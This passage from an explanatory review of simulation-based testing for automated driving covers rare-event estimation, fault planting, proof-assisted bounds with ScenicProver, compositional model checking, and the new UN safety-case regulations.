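In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the idea to a complete driving system on a simulated motorway. They learned a model of ordinary traffic from recorded driving, used the cross-entropy method to shift it towards dangerous behaviour, and weighted the results. They reported that this was 2 to 20 times faster than plain random sampling. In 2023, Feng and colleagues reported a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times in *Nature*. They trained the surrounding vehicles by reinforcement learning, and removed uneventful moments from the training data to concentrate learning on the few that matter. They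 also tested a real car on a track, reacting to simulated traffic. The two speed-ups are not comparable, because the possible speed-up grows as failures become rarer.

*From Research to Practice*, a 2026 review of testing research by Song, Nouri and colleagues, describes a 2025 method by Ji and colleagues. The method learns a distribution from recorded car-following and then uses subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose one random run in ten has a margin below some threshold. The method makes small random changes to those runs, keeps the results that stay below the threshold, and picks a lower threshold that a tenth of them reach. If 17% of the runs below the third threshold fail, the estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 0.017%. Like the other guided methods, it would reach the emergency brake's glare window only by luck.

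### Probabilities that belong to the scenario

All these figures describe the distribution in the scenario program, not real traffic. On a road where the sun is in the glare window for a fifth of all drives, the same car with the same software has an emergency brake failure probability of 1.4% instead of 0.017%, about 80 times as high.

Both percentages apply only when a pedestrian is in the road, because the program puts one there in every run. To convert them into collision rates, a tester needs data from outside the simulator on how often that happens. If a pedestrian steps out 30 to 60 metres ahead once every 100,000 km (an invented figure), the car hits one about every 580 million km with evenly distributed sun positions, and about every 7 million km on the sunny road. An error in either distribution can therefore matter far more than the statistical error in the simulations.

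A tester who later gets better traffic data can sometimes reuse old runs by applying importance weights to match the new distribution. But a plain random sample of 10,000 emergency-brake runs contains only about 25 with glare, and each of those would have to count as 80 runs on the sunny road, so it would be better to simulate more runs with glare.

### Planting known faults

Mutation testing, a technique from software engineering, is one way to check whether a search can detect failures. The tester deliberately introduces faults into the system, runs the search with its usual budget, and checks whether it finds the resulting failures.

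Some checks take only minutes, such as running the emergency brake with the brakes disconnected. It should fail every run, and if the monitor doesn't report that, something is wrong with the monitor. Giamattei and colleagues found that a random-testing baseline had been missing most of its collisions, and this kind of test might have revealed the error at once.

Planting faults that are harder to find tests how well the search works. A tester could plant glare windows of the same size at random sun positions, one at a time. The grid of 10,000 runs would find about a fifth of them, while 10,000 random runs would find about 82%. For a neural network, the tester could leave one kind of image, such as wet roads at night, out of the training data and check whether the search finds failures in those conditions.

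A search that finds no failure is stronger evidence that no fault remains when its detection rate is higher. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that a particular kind of fault remains. If the search finds 90% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to 9%. If it finds only 10% of them, the chance is still 47%. The detection rate is also uncertain. When a search finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 68% to 99%.

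The main weakness of planting faults is that engineers can plant only the ones they think of, which may be easier to find than others. Reintroducing real bugs from earlier versions is more realistic, but those bugs may also be easier to find, since someone has already found them. Planted faults can reveal that the search is missing a parameter only if the people planting them don't know which parameters it varies.

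### Proving one part and testing the rest

Most random test runs cover situations that are plainly safe, and a proof can remove the need to test these. Here, the proof shows that the emergency brake's margin is never less than 6.4 metres outside the glare window, so only the glare window, 0.25% of the scenario, needs testing. If 69 of 1,000 random runs in that window fail, the failure probability in glare is at most 8.4% with 95% confidence. Over the whole scenario, it is then at most 0.25% × 8.4%, or 0.021%. By comparison, 1,000 runs over the whole scenario without a failure gave a bound of 0.3%.

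ScenicProver computes a lower bound on how often a whole system with several components meets its requirement. The user writes a *contract* for each component, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The evidence for a contract can be a formal proof, a set of random simulations or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. ScenicProver combines the contracts to get the bound, and prints the argument as a tree that shows which evidence supports which claim.

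The rules for combining component results are conservative. If one component breaks its contract at most 1% of the time and another at most 4%, the two together fail at most 5% of the time, regardless of how their failures overlap. Confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at 99.8%.

Vin and colleagues tried the tool on a simplified emergency brake that keeps a car from getting too close to the one ahead. It estimates the distance as the median of readings from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar's imagined manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's guarantees that it is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports.

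These conditions covered 35% of the scenario, and the team simulated only the other 65%. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that the controller brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is too short. They assumed that the speedometer is accurate and that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time.

With the sensor guarantees, ScenicProver showed with 99.8% confidence, after eight hours of simulation, that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Without them, eight hours of simulation gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. The tool needed only 15 minutes with the guarantees to exceed that bound.

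The time saved on the 35% can't explain that. In 15 minutes the tool could cover only about a twentieth as many cases as the other analysis covered in eight hours, and a smaller sample with the same failure rate gives a weaker bound. The analysis with guarantees must have counted a smaller share of failures, probably because it assumes that the sensors are accurate in conditions where the simulated sensors were sometimes inaccurate. If so, much of the gain comes from that assumption, and the higher figure is reliable only if the manufacturers' specifications are accurate.

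A second case study, a drone flying along a wall in wind, is easier to interpret. The guarantees covered 53% of that scenario and raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81% after eight hours, which halved the allowed failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%. The zero-failure formula predicts about the same drop if neither analysis found a failure and one covered twice as many cases.

Writing the proofs for the emergency brake by hand took a lot of time. For the drone, the coding agent Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes, and Lean checked them. When engineers retrain one component, they have to retest only that component, which partly solves the problem of a changing system. The guarantee still covers only the simulated car, as Vin and colleagues acknowledge, and the simulated sensors returned the true distance with errors added. A bound of 94.59% also allows more than one failure in 20.

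### Reusing runs of short scenarios

Statistical model checking uses random runs to estimate how often a system meets its specification. It normally needs a new set of simulations for each scenario, even one made by joining earlier scenarios. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, simulate short pieces of road separately and then calculate the result for longer routes.

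The calculation has to account for what happened earlier on the route. For example, a rule might allow a car to come almost to a stop only once. Suppose that after a straight road, 80% of cars have not yet done so, 15% have done so once and 5% have already broken the rule. At the next junction, 5% of the cars with no earlier near-stop break the rule, as do 30% of those with one. The share of cars that have broken the rule is then 5% + 0.80 × 5% + 0.15 × 30%, or 13.5%.

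Cars may reach the junction in different states from those in which the separate junction runs began. Importance weights also correct for this difference. If half of the junction runs started above 10 m/s but only a fifth of cars leave the straight road that fast, each fast run counts as 0.4 and each slow one as 1.6. The team estimated the weights by smoothing the recorded states into continuous distributions.

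The tests covered a neural driving policy in MetaDrive on seven routes with four specifications, 28 combinations in all. Direct testing ran each route 1,000 times. The new method ran each of four short pieces 1,000 times and used the results for all seven routes. The table gives the estimated probability that the car obeyed a rule against driving very slowly for more than three time steps in a row.

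| Route | Direct | Calculated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, junction | 67.5% | 70.7% | +3.2 |
| Straight, junction, straight | 65.2% | 69.0% | +3.8 |
| Straight, roundabout, curve | 43.1% | 47.4% | +4.3 |
| Curve, straight, junction, straight | 56.7% | 62.1% | +5.4 |
| Curve, junction, straight, junction, curve | 38.2% | 38.2% | 0.0 |
| Straight, then one of curve, junction or roundabout | 98.0% | 95.8% | −2.2 |
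| Straight, then all three in random order | 91.5% | 89.4% | −2.1 |

A direct estimate from 1,000 runs can be off by about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain several of these differences. But the four largest all make the car look better than it did in direct testing, which is more dangerous than making it look worse.

The last two rows can't describe the same conditions as the others. If a third of the cars go on to a junction and 32.5% of those break the rule, the overall figure can't exceed 89.2%, but the table has 98.0%. The pieces of road presumably differed, so comparing the two methods within each row is safer than comparing the routes.

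The largest difference over all 28 combinations was 11.6 percentage points, for a rule about sustained steering on the route with three pieces in random order. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to the joins between pieces, where cars arrived in states that the separate runs had seldom covered. Weighting can't make up for missing runs, so they recommend starting each piece from a wide variety of speeds and headings.

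The method also assumes that the driving system reacts only to the current situation. A system that remembers a pedestrian who has walked behind a van would break that assumption. An error of a few percentage points may not matter when comparing early designs, but it would matter for approval because it is far larger than any acceptable probability of a collision.

### Safety cases and approval

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as when the sun blinds a camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. Falsification turns unknown unsafe scenarios into known ones, so that engineers can fix how the system handles them. When a search finds no failure, there may be no unknown unsafe scenarios, or the search may have missed them, so the developer needs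 other evidence to argue that few remain.

Regulators now ask for that argument in the form of a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 on automated driving systems, according to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. A summary of the proposal, UNECE's *ADS* (2026) (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum), lists its main requirements:

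- a safety management system at the manufacturer
- validation by virtual, track and real-world testing
- a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road

UN Regulation 185 covers similar subjects under a different treaty, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation 26 does not directly affect manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory either starts its own process for adopting some or all of it or gives written notice of why it can't.

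China has its own national standard, GB 44721-2026. In January, China's representative told a UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A co-chair of the group that wrote the UN drafts told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore has to explain which claims its simulations support, and an assessor has to judge the explanation. Completing a set number of simulations without a failure is not enough to gain approval.

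The assessor can also run tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to clarify the draft regulation, says that the choice of these confirmatory tests depends on the system, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider the manufacturer's claims. The tests may be virtual if they stay within the simulation tools' limits, which ISO/PAS 34506 could help establish.

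The regulation also leaves the manufacturer some freedom over the specification. An automated system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Proposed wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this standard as a general concept and says manufacturers should explain how they apply it, without presuming that any one approach is better. The choice of approach can matter a great deal, because different models of a careful driver give different results for which collisions a system should have avoided.

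### What engineers in industry use

Song and colleagues asked 21 practitioners at one large car company about testing research. Practitioners there proposed 12 open questions, and five of them rated the questions for importance and urgency on a scale from 1 to 5. Two questions tied for the highest rating, 4.4: how the move to end-to-end driving networks affects testing, and how to argue that the testing of such a network is complete. The next highest, at 4.2, was how to show that a simulation is credible.

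The researchers then selected 17 relevant papers from nearly 1,400 search results. Sixteen present methods for generating dangerous scenarios. Only one addresses completeness, and even its method does not guarantee it. The method selects recorded scenarios for each driving skill, such as changing lanes, and learns realistic parameter combinations from them. The practitioners said this resembled their own coverage-driven testing with real-world data, but that they still didn't know what level of coverage to aim for or how coverage relates to safety.

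They already use techniques similar to subset simulation but find scenarios with many parameters difficult. They particularly liked a method that calculates the hardest situations a car can still physically handle, because differences between software versions show up most clearly there. They were also interested in a method that searches for clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from a driving system, because they had seen perception systems miss people whose clothes blended into the background.

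They were less keen on MORLOT, whose scenarios they found hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. Guided search of this kind is also hard to apply in practice because many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't freely modify, which leaves an algorithm little to vary. These are the views of one company, and some reactions may have been hasty because the team presented the papers one after another in a workshop.

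### Whether a clean search should count towards approval

There is a reasonable case for counting a search that finds no failure as evidence of safety. A safety case combines many kinds of imperfect evidence, and a search that found most of the planted faults and then found nothing in the final software is better evidence than many other kinds. Random sampling can't estimate very low failure probabilities in a practical time, and road testing is slower still. If clean searches didn't count, a manufacturer would have less reason to pay for thorough ones, which mostly find more failures to repair.

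The argument against giving credit for a search that finds no failure is that the manufacturer chooses the parameters, ranges, specification and budget, and the easiest way to get a clean result is to search badly. For example, a grid that misses the conditions in which glare causes a failure produces a better record than a random sample that includes them. An assessor who gave credit for clean results without checking the quality of the search would therefore favor the manufacturer that used the grid.

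The second argument is stronger as long as the manufacturer reports only that the search found no failure. A failure is strong evidence because an assessor can rerun it and watch the collision, but to check a clean result, the assessor has to examine the whole search. The assessor could do this at least in part by planting faults without telling the manufacturer what they are, drawing a separate random sample and calculating its bound, and asking which failures earlier searches found and how engineers repaired them. With those checks, a clean search deserves some credit, although nobody should convert it into a failure probability.

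None of the checks would reveal a cause of failure that neither the manufacturer nor the assessor had thought of, or one that the simulator can't reproduce. Such failures appear first on the road, and the UN rules depend on monitoring and reporting to catch them there.
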